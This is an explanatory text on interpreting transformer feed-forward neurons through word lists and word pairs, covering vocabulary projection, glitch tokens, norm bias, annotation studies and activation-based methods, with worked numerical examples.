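# Interpreting Transformer Neurons with Word Lists and Word Pairs, and Checking That the Relations Are Real

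## What a neuron is and what its words are meant to show

A neuron in a transformer language model is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. It computes a single number from the model's internal state at one position in the text, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the state. Training sets the weights, and nobody chooses what each neuron does. OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public, has 352,256 neurons (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

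Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by listing the words that make it fire or the words whose probability it raises, or by pairing a word on the input side with a word on the output side. They then name what the words have in common and treat that name as the neuron's meaning. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) mention safety assessment, bias detection and model editing as possible uses for such explanations. An explanation that sounds right but is wrong would damage all three.

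### From tokens to neurons

A language model works on tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens. Fragments often appear in word lists. For example, one OLMo-7B neuron that fires on "Egypt" promotes "ian", the ending of "Egyptian".

The embedding matrix holds one vector for each token, and the model starts by looking up the vector for the token at each position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each position as carrying a running vector from then on, called the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. Both read the residual stream and add a vector to it. At the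 end, the unembedding matrix, which also holds one vector for each token, converts the final residual stream vector into scores called logits. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with that final vector, so it is high when the two point in similar directions. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" more loosely, for any single dimension of any component's output. There is a mathematical reason to prefer the hidden units of the feed-forward layer. If a layer only multiplied its input by one matrix and then by another, we could rotate the values in between, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get the same output, so no single value in between would be special. But the feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each hidden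 value separately, so such a rotation would generally change the output. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that single neurons are therefore more likely to be meaningful on their own, though the argument doesn't prove that they are.

### What one neuron adds

A plain neuron, the kind in GPT-2, has an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out. Write x for the residual stream after a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and f for the nonlinear function. Leaving out bias terms, the neuron computes

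a = f(x · w_in)

and adds a × w_out to the residual stream. The number a is its activation. The feed-forward layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons.

Llama, Gemma, OLMo and many other recent models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors, the gate vector w_gate and the in vector w_in:

a = f(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

The neuron again adds a × w_out. In these models f is usually Swish or GeLU, smooth curves that stay close to the input when it is positive and close to zero when it is negative. The second factor, x · w_in, can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. If x · w_gate is 3 and x · w_in is −2, Swish of 3 is about 2.86 and the activation is about 2.86 × −2, or −5.7, so the neuron subtracts about 5.7 × w_out. The same gated neuron can therefore promote a set of words in one sentence and suppress them in another.

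In both designs the contribution is a scalar that depends on the text times a vector that does not. This is why anyone can attach words to a neuron in the first place. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, spell out the consequence for a token t with unembedding vector u_t. The neuron's direct contribution to that token's logit is

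a × (w_out · u_t)

where w_out · u_t is a static score, the same for every input, and a is a dynamic coefficient, the same for every token. A positive activation changes how hard the neuron pushes but leaves the ranking of tokens alone. A negative activation turns the ranking upside down, so the tokens at the bottom become the ones that the neuron promotes. Note the word "direct". Later layers also read what the neuron wrote, and their reactions to it do not appear in this formula.

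### Lists, pairs, relations and concepts

A word list is the set of top-ranked tokens that a stated rule assigns to a neuron. The rule may rank tokens by static score, a technique called vocabulary projection, or collect tokens from text on which the neuron fires strongly. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues print a GPT-2 list, "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi", that most readers would call food and drink. Food and drink is a concept, which Sajjad and colleagues define loosely as a group of words that share some linguistic property. The property can be spelling (words that end in "ed"), grammar (gerunds) or meaning (names of cities).

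A word pair has a source word and a target word, and the claim is that some part of the model leads from the source to the target. A relation is the rule that a set of pairs shares. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) specifies "country to capital" by a set of pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), and "synonym" by pairs such as (talk, speak). The paper studies attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, but the definition also applies to neurons. For a word list, the relation is that all the words fall under one concept.

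The natural way to get a pair from a neuron is to take the source from its input side and the target from its output side, but the two sides need not match. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the input vector detects a pattern in the text and the output vector promotes the tokens likely to follow it. They checked this on a 16-layer model by finding the passage that activated each neuron most strongly and comparing the word that came next with the token that the output vector ranked first. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 upward, agreement rose to as much as 3.5%, which is thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the two still differed for nearly every neuron. The test is strict because it compares a single token with a single passage, but it shows that a match between the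 two sides can't be assumed.

### Four claims, and the evidence for each

Going from a word list to a statement about the model takes four claims, and people often make them in a single breath:

1. These words rank highest for this neuron.
2. The words share a relation.
3. The neuron represents that relation.
4. The model uses the neuron's representation of it.

Anyone can repeat the ranking with only the model's weights or activations and an exact rule for which vector to use, which end of the ranking to take, and how many tokens to list. The resulting list establishes very little, because any vector, even one filled with random numbers, has thirty top-ranked tokens.

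Judging whether a neuron's top words share a relation requires someone who knows the language and a baseline, the result of the same procedure where there should be nothing to find. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns that covered at least four of a neuron's top 30 tokens. The students assigned 37% of the tokens to some concept in GPT-2 and 55.1% in WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia text. For random vectors with matching mean and spread, they assigned 16% and 22.7%, about two fifths of the share for real neurons. They found no semantic or syntactic patterns in WikiLM's random vectors, and in GPT-2's they marked 4% of tokens as semantic, against 24.9% for real neurons. A shared theme of meaning is therefore better evidence of a real pattern than a cluster of names. Geva and colleagues think the students also missed real patterns, since rare words, fragments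 and homonyms are hard to interpret without context.

Even if the words on a neuron's list do have something in common, the neuron may not represent it, and testing whether it does takes text that wasn't used to make the list. Huang and colleagues read a label such as "days of the week" as a prediction that the neuron fires on all strings the label covers and on no others. They tested this on 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, using labels that GPT-4 had written and scored as very good. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test strings its label covered, and only 50% of the strings it fired on were covered by the label. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but did not fire on "Thursday" in another, and it fired on something other than a day in a sentence about Philadelphia.

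A neuron could pass that test perfectly even if the model made no use of it. Sajjad and colleagues point out that methods based on observing activations find where a model encodes a concept but do not measure whether its predictions depend on that concept. Measuring this requires intervening on the neuron. One way is to remove all or part of it (ablation) and measure what changes. Another is to replace its activation with a different value. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the activation it had for another year should change the answer to match. Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on GPT-4's labels and found no evidence that the neurons mediated the labeled concepts. A negative result for one neuron does not mean that the model lacks the concept, which may be spread over many neurons.

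### Neurons with more than one concept

Most neurons represent several relations, although the last two claims treat a neuron as if it had only one. A polysemantic neuron serves several unrelated concepts, and a monosemantic neuron serves exactly one. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, show single neurons in early layers that fire on many unrelated word sequences. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions stores them in overlapping directions. The features then interfere with each other somewhat, and each neuron takes part in many of them. A single word list taken from such a neuron may mix its concepts or show only the strongest. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weight vectors into separate directions,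 each with its own word list. When they removed the direction that best matched a given input, the neuron's activation on that input fell toward zero, while removing a different direction left it almost unchanged. On Gemma-2, they also tried a method that needs less computation, taking the top tokens of the undivided vector, masking them, and taking the next batch, but it did no better than chance. Finding a second concept shows that a neuron is polysemantic, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is monosemantic, and Gurnee and colleagues say that conclusive claims of monosemanticity are still out of reach.

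### Valid in the language, faithful to the neuron

The four claims involve two properties of a word pair, validity and faithfulness, and a pair can have either one without the other. A pair is valid if its words stand in the named relation, which one can judge by consulting a dictionary or a competent speaker, without examining the model. It is faithful if it correctly predicts what the neuron responds to or causes, which one can judge only by examining the model.

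| | Faithful to the neuron | Not faithful to the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Valid in the language | "here" → "there", as opposites. An OLMo-7B neuron has "here" near the top of both input vectors and "there" at the top of its output vector, and fired hardest on "here or" (Gerstner and Schütze). | "Wednesday" and "Thursday", as days of the week. The GPT-2 XL neuron with that label fired on the one and missed the other (Huang and colleagues). |
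| Not valid in the language | "at" → "when", as a phrase. An OLMo-7B neuron promotes "when" after "at", where English calls for "at once" (Gerstner and Schütze). | "here" → "coffee", as opposites: an invented pair for the "here" and "there" neuron. The words are not opposites, and the neuron promotes "there". |

The "at" and "when" neuron is probably not a mistake in the analysis, though it looks like one. It is a gated neuron with "when" at the negative end of its output vector, so it promotes "when" if its activation is negative. In a sample of 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text, its strongest negative activation was on the last word of "puts you on multiple webpages at". No English speaker would continue with "when", and the actual continuation, "as soon as", is no better. Gerstner and Schütze then found what seems to be another version of the same text, which did contain "at when".

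They guess that software paraphrased a text by replacing "once" with synonyms, even in the fixed phrase "at once", and that OLMo was trained on the resulting "at when". Many of the neuron's other strong negative activations fall on "at" where the text should say "at once". The neuron's behavior is better supported than this explanation of its origin, since the weights and the text agree. But Gerstner and Schütze ran no ablation on this neuron or on the one for "here" and "there", so it is unknown whether OLMo's predictions depend on either.

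A dictionary check would reject "at" → "when" and keep "Wednesday" and "Thursday", the opposite of what we need to learn what the neurons do. Correcting the first pair to "at" → "once" would make it good English but a false description of a neuron whose output vector singles out "when".

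## Making a word list from a neuron's weights

Vocabulary projection scores every token in the vocabulary against one of a neuron's weight vectors. It needs only the model's weights, with no text and no run of the model, and it takes five steps:

1. Choose a vector: the output vector or an input vector (in a gated neuron, the gate vector or the in vector).
2. Multiply it by the embedding or unembedding matrix. This gives one score per token, the dot product of the neuron's vector with the token's vector.
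3. Sort the tokens by score.
4. Keep the k highest and the k lowest.
5. Clean up fragments, duplicates and junk.

Every step except the sorting involves a choice, and two people who choose differently can end up with different words for the same neuron.

### Choosing the vector and the matrix

We multiply a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix because the model uses that matrix to compute its logits. This gives the neuron's static scores, one for each token. A word list made from these scores shows which tokens' logits the neuron raises or lowers, but not when the neuron fires.

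Input vectors are harder to turn into word lists because the neuron applies them to the residual stream, which changes from layer to layer. In the first layers, the stream consists largely of the current token's embedding, so the embedding matrix is the natural choice. A high score means that the token itself activates the neuron. In the last layers, the stream already points toward the tokens the model is about to predict, so the unembedding matrix fits better. A high score for "Paris" there suggests that the neuron fires when "Paris" is a likely next word, whether or not it has appeared in the text.

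Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists GPT-2 and Gemma as tied, and Llama, Mistral and OLMo as untied. Tying removes the choice of matrix, but the word list is still ambiguous. If "Paris" ranks high for an input vector in GPT-2, the neuron may respond to "Paris" as the word just read or as the predicted next word.

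Avrahamy and colleagues use the unembedding matrix for both input and output vectors, and choose layers that suit it. In Gemma-2, which ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, they use an early layer (4) and a later one (18). In Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't tie them, they use only layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream lines up better with the unembedding matrix. For input vectors from an early layer of an untied model, the embedding matrix is worth trying too.

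### A worked example

Suppose a neuron's output vector is (2, −1) and the vocabulary has four tokens, one of them junk. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same. If the vector for Paris is (1.0, −0.2), the raw score for Paris is the dot product, 2 × 1.0 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 2.2.

| Token | Vector | Length | Raw score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| junk | (2.0, 1.5) | 2.50 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
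| Paris | (1.0, −0.2) | 1.02 | 2.2 | 0.96 |
| Rome | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.91 | 1.9 | 0.94 |
| pasta | (0.2, −0.9) | 0.92 | 1.3 | 0.63 |

The junk token ranks first by raw score but last by cosine. The raw score is a dot product, which equals the length of the neuron's vector times the length of the token's vector times the cosine of the angle between them. The neuron's length is the same in every row, so the raw score ranks tokens by length times cosine, while the cosine ranks them by angle alone. The junk token's vector points in a rather different direction from the neuron's, but it is long enough to give the token the highest raw score, an effect called norm bias.

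For an output vector, the raw score correctly measures the neuron's effect on each token's logit, and this neuron does raise junk's logit more than that of Paris. But a long token vector gets a large positive or negative score from many neurons. An output vector of (1, 1) would give junk 3.5 and Paris only 0.8, and an output vector of (−2, 1) would put junk at the bottom with −2.5. When a token appears at the top or bottom of many neurons' lists, that is evidence about the token, not the neuron. So the raw ranking is the right one for predicting logits, but the cosine ranking is often better for guessing what the neuron is about.

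There is less reason to use raw scores for input vectors. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before it reaches the neuron, so in the first layer a long embedding loses most of its advantage, and the cosine is closer than the raw score to what the neuron computes.

Cosine can also mislead, because it ignores the length of a token's vector. A fifth token with the vector (0.02, −0.01) would have a raw score of 0.05, far below the others, but it would rank first by cosine, with a value of 1, because it points in exactly the neuron's direction. If training never moved that token far from zero, its direction may be meaningless.

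### Glitch tokens

Real vocabularies contain many tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training text, and these are often called glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo call them under-trained and explain that developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from one collection of text and train the model on another. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from merging frequent neighbouring pieces, so a string that is common in the first collection but rare in the second gets a token that almost never appears in training. GPT-2's vocabulary includes usernames such as "RandomRedditor" for this reason. Merging also leaves behind intermediate pieces, such as "TheNitrome" from "TheNitromeFan".

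Land and Bartolo tested suspected under-trained tokens with repetitive prompts that make a model give an ordinary token a high probability. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. They confirmed 67 of 999 suspects in GPT-2 XL, 3,161 of 5,117 in Gemma 2B, and 200 of 999 in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but whose training text probably differs more from the text used to train that tokenizer. Confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary. Even 0.1% of GPT-2's vocabulary is 50 tokens, more than enough to fill a list of 30.

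How these tokens distort a list depends on the matrix. Avrahamy and colleagues mask known glitch tokens because their extreme vector lengths pulled the search toward them, as with the junk token above. But a glitch token's vector can also be short. In an untied model, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text, apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights toward zero. The embedding of an unseen token therefore stays short or gets shorter. Its raw score is close to zero, but cosine ignores length and can wrongly rank it high.

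Output embeddings behave differently because every training step affects the whole unembedding matrix. Training repeatedly pushes the embedding of a token that is never the right answer away from the model's average output vector. All such tokens get much the same push, so their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. A neuron whose output vector lies along that direction will have many of these tokens at one end of its list. *GlitchProber* (2024) describes an earlier tool, GlitchHunter, that detects glitch tokens by looking for this kind of clustering in the embedding space.

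To find tokens that may be under-trained in a tied model, Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of some tokens known to be unused and look for other tokens whose embeddings point in a similar direction. In an untied model, they look for short input embeddings, which doesn't require knowing any unused tokens beforehand. They could check both measures on OLMo because its training text is public. Both correlated closely with how often each token had occurred in training.

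Deleting every rare token without a note would be a mistake, though. Geva and colleagues found a group of neurons in the upper layers of GPT-2 and WikiLM whose output vectors promote generally unlikely tokens. These neurons were mostly active on very short inputs or where the next token was easy to guess. The researchers suggest that these neurons pass along a prediction the model has already made. For such a neuron, a list of odd tokens may be accurate. Making the list twice, with and without the suspect tokens, is safer.

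### Centring and layer normalisation

Token vectors often share a common component, and centring removes it by subtracting the average token vector μ from each of them. For raw scores this changes nothing that matters, since

w · (u_t − μ) = w · u_t − w · μ

and the last term is the same for every token. In the worked example μ is (1.025, 0.075), every score falls by 1.975, and junk still comes first. The cosine ranking can change, because centring alters both the lengths and the angles. With centred vectors the order becomes Paris, junk, Rome, pasta. Four tokens exaggerate the effect, since junk makes up a quarter of the average, but anyone who reports cosines should say whether they centred the vectors first.

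Centring also matters when searching from words to neurons. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) averaged the vectors of "cm", "kg" and "inches" and ranked neurons by their dot product with that average, which found neurons related to measurement. They subtracted μ first and found the results easier to interpret. Here the subtraction does affect the ranking, because w · μ differs between neurons.

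Most models apply a final layer normalisation to the residual stream before the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Dar and colleagues leave these steps out of their derivation because, they argue, normalisation changes the size of an update and not its direction. This is true of the division, which scales all scores equally, but the other steps can change the vector's direction and the ranking of the tokens.

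Geva and colleagues measured how much this matters by projecting every output vector in GPT-2 with and without layer normalisation. The two top-30 lists shared an average of 64.5% of the distinct tokens across both, or about 23 or 24 tokens. The overlap with random vectors was about zero. A broad theme should survive a change of six or seven tokens, but a concept based on only four tokens can appear or disappear. The check also normalises a neuron's vector on its own, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream, of which the neuron's contribution is a small part.

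One way around the choice is to multiply the learned weights into the unembedding matrix beforehand, so that the projection takes them into account. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), a program for inspecting models, instead lets the user decide whether to apply the final normalisation before projecting the residual stream.

### How many tokens to keep, and how to clean them

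No theory determines k, the number of tokens to list. Geva and colleagues show their annotators 30 tokens, Avrahamy and colleagues take 50, and Dar and colleagues use 100 when they compare lists by computer. A short list may miss a neuron's weaker themes, while a long one is more likely to contain chance patterns. Printing the scores beside the words helps, because a list whose scores drop steeply after five tokens calls for a different interpretation from one whose scores stay flat.

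A word list should include both the top and bottom tokens of the ranking. Tufanov and colleagues treat the top tokens as promoted and the bottom ones as suppressed. Their tool projects the update that a component makes on a particular text, so the result already reflects the sign of the activation. A list made from the weights alone doesn't, and when a gated neuron's activation is negative, the neuron promotes the bottom tokens and suppresses the top ones. Activations of plain neurons can also be negative, and in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues sometimes found such activations among the ten largest contributions in a layer. Sorting by absolute value is worse than keeping only one end, because it mixes promoted and suppressed tokens in a single list.

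Duplicates are the most common problem to clean up. One neuron in a 24-layer GPT-2 has the top ten tokens "thank, THANK, thanks, thank, Thank, apologies, Thank, thanks, Thanks, apologise". Entries that look identical are separate tokens that differ in a character the printout doesn't show, such as a leading space. Ignoring case and spaces leaves four words. Without this step, the five variants of "thank" alone would satisfy a rule that requires four related tokens.

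Completing a word fragment takes some guessing. Another neuron in the same model promotes "transparency", "disclosure" and "humility", along with "parency" and "iquette". These fragments are probably the ends of "transparency" and "etiquette", which both fit the theme. But people who complete a fragment have usually seen the rest of the list and tend to choose a word that fits it, so the list should show the original fragment beside the guess. Some tokens hold only some of the bytes of a single character. They don't correspond to any readable text, so they can't be completed, only marked as unreadable.

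### The annotation study of 2022

Geva and colleagues had people judge such lists. Their study is now dated, since both of its models are from 2019 and have plain neurons, unlike the gated models that most researchers study today. It is still worth reading because it clearly describes what the annotators saw and had to do.

WikiLM has 16 layers and a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. The GPT-2 in the annotation task has 12 layers and a vocabulary that includes word fragments. The two models have about 100,000 neurons in total. The researchers drew ten output vectors at random from each layer, 160 from WikiLM and 120 from GPT-2, and projected each one. The graduate students classed every pattern of four or more tokens as semantic (mammals, for example) or syntactic (past-tense verbs, for example), with an optional description. They had a third class, "names", for WikiLM because its vocabulary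 contains many names. Annotating a vector took 8.5 minutes on average, or roughly 40 hours for all 280.

For WikiLM, the students also got a short description of each word. The researchers took it from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, or from Wikipedia if WordNet had no entry. In the one annotated list that the paper prints in full, 24 of the 30 words are labeled "positions/directions", among them "front", "rear", "aft" and "northbound". The descriptions could mislead by giving a different sense of the word. WordNet described "posterior" as the part of the body one sits on, but the annotator included the word anyway. The description of "hind" was of a spotted fish, and the annotator left the word out, though it also means "rear". A second pattern in the list, "naming", covers only "Name", "name" and "surname", one token short of the minimum of four.

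In both models, the students tied more than twice as many tokens to a concept for real vectors as for random ones. For real vectors, the share of tokens tied to a concept ranged across layers from 40% to 70% in WikiLM and from 20% to 65% in GPT-2. The students found patterns in all layers, whereas earlier work had found readable output vectors mainly in the upper ones. Real vectors averaged 1.5 concepts in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2, compared with about 0.5 for random vectors.

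The students also annotated the summed output of whole feed-forward layers. Excluding patterns of stopwords and punctuation, they could link only 19.7% of the tokens to a concept in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2. Both figures are lower than for random vectors, which is a good reason to project neurons one by one.

The researchers searched the 24-layer GPT-2 for neurons whose top tokens seemed safe and polite, including the "thank" neuron. They picked ten by hand in under five minutes and fixed the activation of each at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Ten neurons picked by an automatic toxicity score reduced it only to 52.7%, so having a person read the lists helped. The hand-picked neurons also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 21.7 to 25.3. The experiment shows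 that strengthening these output vectors has roughly the effect their words suggest, but not that the model uses the same neurons to stay polite when nobody fixes their activations.

### Projecting every weight in the model

Geva and colleagues projected only output vectors, which are added to the residual stream like everything else that contributes to the logits. Dar and colleagues also projected the input vectors and the attention matrices. Projecting the attention matrices gives scores for pairs of tokens.

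Their argument starts from the dot product x · w_in between the residual stream and an input vector. Let E be the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, and let E′ be a matrix that undoes it, so that EE′ is the identity. Then

x · w_in = (xE) · (E′w_in)

The first factor is the residual stream projected onto the vocabulary, which gives one score per token. The neuron's input is the dot product of these scores and the second factor, E′w_in, so if the scores are interpretable, E′w_in should be too. It is the input vector written in terms of tokens.

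The standard choice for E′ is the pseudo-inverse, which makes the equation exact. Dar and colleagues instead use the transpose of E, which makes the equation approximate. It gives the dot product of w_in with each token vector, the same operation as for output vectors. People read only the top of the list, not all 50,000 scores, so a good method should lose little when the rest is dropped. In a test on random vectors, the researchers kept 1,000 entries and scored how closely the shortened lists reproduced the original dot products. The transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10. The pseudo-inverse tends to do better with much longer lists, so the transpose is suited to lists that people will read.

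Several experiments on GPT-2 support the extension. The researchers ran a 24-layer version on 60 film reviews and compared the top 100 tokens of the residual stream after each layer with those of the layer's most active vectors. These tokens overlapped more than when the residual stream was taken at random from elsewhere. The researchers also trained a 12-layer GPT-2 to tell positive reviews from negative ones and projected the change in its weights. The lists for the input vectors often contained words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" but, to the researchers' surprise, those for the output vectors did not.

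Their result on BERT, an older type of language model, is perhaps more convincing because nobody had to judge any words. They took two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points and matched the layers by the similarity of their weights. Each layer tended to match its counterpart in the other copy after projection, but the matching looked random without it. In a harder test, they carried internal states from one GPT-2 model into another by way of the vocabulary, then had the second model classify reviews. Only 3 of 11 attempts beat guessing, with about 70% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing.

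The word lists for individual neurons are weaker evidence. Dar and colleagues print examples in which the input and output lists share a topic, such as months or organs of the body. They drew these at random from the only about 5% of neurons whose two top-100 lists overlap by at least 15%. The derivation assumes that the model computes its logits from the last residual stream with a single matrix. GPT-2 does, but BERT has an extra nonlinear step there, so the theory doesn't strictly cover the BERT result.

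### Rebuilding the vector from words

A list of top words doesn't show how much of the vector those words account for. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) addressed this by trying to rebuild the input vectors of GPT-2 small from token embeddings.

For each neuron, the method starts with the tokens whose embeddings are most similar to the neuron's input vector. It goes through them in order of similarity and adds an embedding to a running sum if this increases the sum's cosine similarity to the neuron's vector. It drops tokens whose own cosine similarity to that vector is below 0.05, and keeps those between 0.05 and 0.1 only if they improve the fit by more than 0.04. Every chosen token has the same weight in the sum. Equal weights are essential because enough token embeddings with freely chosen weights can produce any vector,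 which would make a good fit meaningless.

A sum of vectors for first names, including "Chris", "Kevin", "Jeff" and "Rebecca", approximates the vector of one first-layer neuron with a cosine of 0.69. Neuronpedia, a public database of neuron descriptions, also labels it a first-name neuron. Over 80% of first-layer neurons reached a cosine of at least 0.5, though for some of them the sum also included vectors from attention heads. The square of the cosine is the share of the neuron vector's squared length that lies along the sum, so a cosine of 0.69 corresponds to about 48% and a cosine of 0.5 to 25%.

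Fitting is a stronger test than reading off top words because it can fail. A neuron's top words may not add up to anything close to its vector. In the worked example, the fit for (2, −1) starts with Paris, at a cosine of 0.96. The procedure leaves out junk, which headed the raw list, because adding it would lower the cosine to 0.64. Adding only Rome or only pasta would lower the cosine slightly, so the procedure stops at Paris. Because it adds one word at a time, it misses the better fit of Paris, Rome and pasta together, which would reach 0.998.

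Knittel and colleagues report no baseline for random vectors, which makes these numbers hard to judge. A rough estimate is possible for GPT-2 small, which has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. If its embeddings pointed in random directions, the 40 closest to an arbitrary vector would each have a cosine of about 0.12 with it, and their sum would have a cosine of about 0.6. Real embeddings of related words point in similar directions, which should make an arbitrary vector harder to fit, so the true baseline is probably lower. Even so, 0.69 isn't impressive by itself. The example is persuasive because most of the chosen tokens are first names, which we wouldn't expect from a search over random directions.

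Words alone were not enough in the middle layers, so the researchers added the output vectors of earlier neurons and attention heads to the pool. With these, 30% to 50% of neurons reached a cosine of at least 0.3, though a cosine of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of a vector's squared length. In the best fit they describe, a second-layer neuron's input vector nearly matches the sign-reversed output vectors of two first-layer neurons, with a cosine of 0.91. The neuron responds to the absence of whatever those two neurons write. Vocabulary projection would still return 30 top tokens for it, even though the fit contains no words.

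## Making a word list from text that activates the neuron

Vocabulary projection can't show when a neuron fires in real sentences, where attention has already mixed information from earlier words into the residual stream. To find that out, researchers run text through the model and collect the words that make the neuron fire:

1. Choose a corpus, meaning a collection of text, and run the model on it.
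2. Record the neuron's activation at every token.
3. Keep the passages with the highest activations, or a sample from across the range.
4. Find the words in each passage that are responsible for the activation.
5. Combine the results into one ranked list.

Making a word list this way takes far more computing than multiplying a vector by a matrix, but it works in every layer and doesn't require deciding whether the embedding or the unembedding matrix fits better. The list covers only the neuron's input side, not the tokens it promotes.

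Many models put a special token at the start of each text. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found that this token causes most of the activations of many neurons in OPT, a family of models from Meta, and left it out of their counts. A neuron with negative activations needs two word lists, one for each sign. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes positive and negative activations separately. For one neuron in layer 31, the positive description mentions the token "applications" and the negative one mentions conjunctions, especially "but".

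### Choosing the text

A word list can't be made for a neuron that never fires on the corpus. Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal text and other material through OPT. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter version, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. They may be unable to fire, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in this text.

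More often the corpus shows only part of what a neuron responds to. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared a corpus search with an automatic search for the five-word sequence that most activates a unit in a small model trained on image captions. For the output unit that predicts the word "race", the best sequence in the corpus was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The automatic search found an ungrammatical string about horses and motorcycles that reached 13.32. Anyone with only the corpus result would have concluded that the unit was about horse racing.

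It helps to take text from several sources. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines chat logs with web text to describe neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets, and counts how many of those datasets supplied the top passages for each neuron. This check takes almost no effort. If all the passages come from one dataset, their common theme may reflect the dataset rather than the neuron.

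### Top examples or the whole range

The highest activations usually give the clearest pattern, but a label that fits them can still be wrong. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an example involving a feature, which is a direction that a separately trained network finds in a model's activations. Researchers label features in much the same way as neurons. This feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits all of those passages, so it has high recall (the share of the firings that a label covers). But its precision (the share of the covered words on which the feature fires) is poor, because the feature doesn't fire on most uses of "stop". Researchers can't discover this by reading only passages where the feature fires. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) makes the same objection to any method that only examines highly activating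 inputs.

Sampling passages across the range of activation strengths can reveal topics that the strongest activations miss. *DECODE* (2026) divides each feature's activating passages into four bands by strength and takes five from each. If a neuron fired most strongly on hospitals and more weakly on schools, its top 20 passages might all be about hospitals, while a sample like this would probably include some schools. Each weak activation has less effect on the output, but there may be many more of them. The sample still contains no passages where the neuron is inactive, so anyone measuring a label's precision has to add some.

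### Words in context

The simplest method is to assign each activation to the token where it occurred. But the activation also depends on the earlier text, so the same word can produce different values in different contexts, as *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) notes. Listing "stop" for the feature above would omit the earlier word that changes its activation.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) uses a language model to write the labels. It gives the model passages in order of activation, with the activating words marked in place, which is how researchers usually present the evidence. It also tells the model that some neurons fire only on specific words, while others fire on nearly every word of a sentence that contains some concept. A word list made by counting the marked words for the second kind of neuron would mostly contain "the", "of" and "and".

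### Correcting for word frequency

Suppose we run 100,000 tokens through a model and a neuron fires on 200 of them, an overall rate of 0.2%. The numbers here are invented:

| Word | Occurrences | Firings | Firing rate | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6,000 | 60 | 1% | 1% |
| hospital | 80 | 48 | 60% | 53% |
| nurse | 50 | 40 | 80% | 67% |
| clinic | 20 | 9 | 45% | 30% |
| Wexford | 1 | 1 | 100% | 9% |

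Ranking words by raw count puts "the" first. Dividing by the number of occurrences moves it to the bottom, since the neuron doesn't activate on 99% of its uses, but this also puts "Wexford" at the top even though it occurs only once. One remedy is to require a minimum number of occurrences. Another is smoothing, shown in the last column, which adds ten imaginary occurrences of each word at the neuron's overall activation rate. This hardly affects common words but lowers the scores of rare ones, so the order becomes "nurse", "hospital", "clinic", "Wexford", "the".

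The correction doesn't explain why 60 of the 200 firings were on "the". The neuron still fires on "the" at five times its overall rate, so these firings are probably not random. They may come from sentences about hospitals, which would mean that the neuron responds to a topic as well as to particular words, and deleting "the" as a stopword would hide that.

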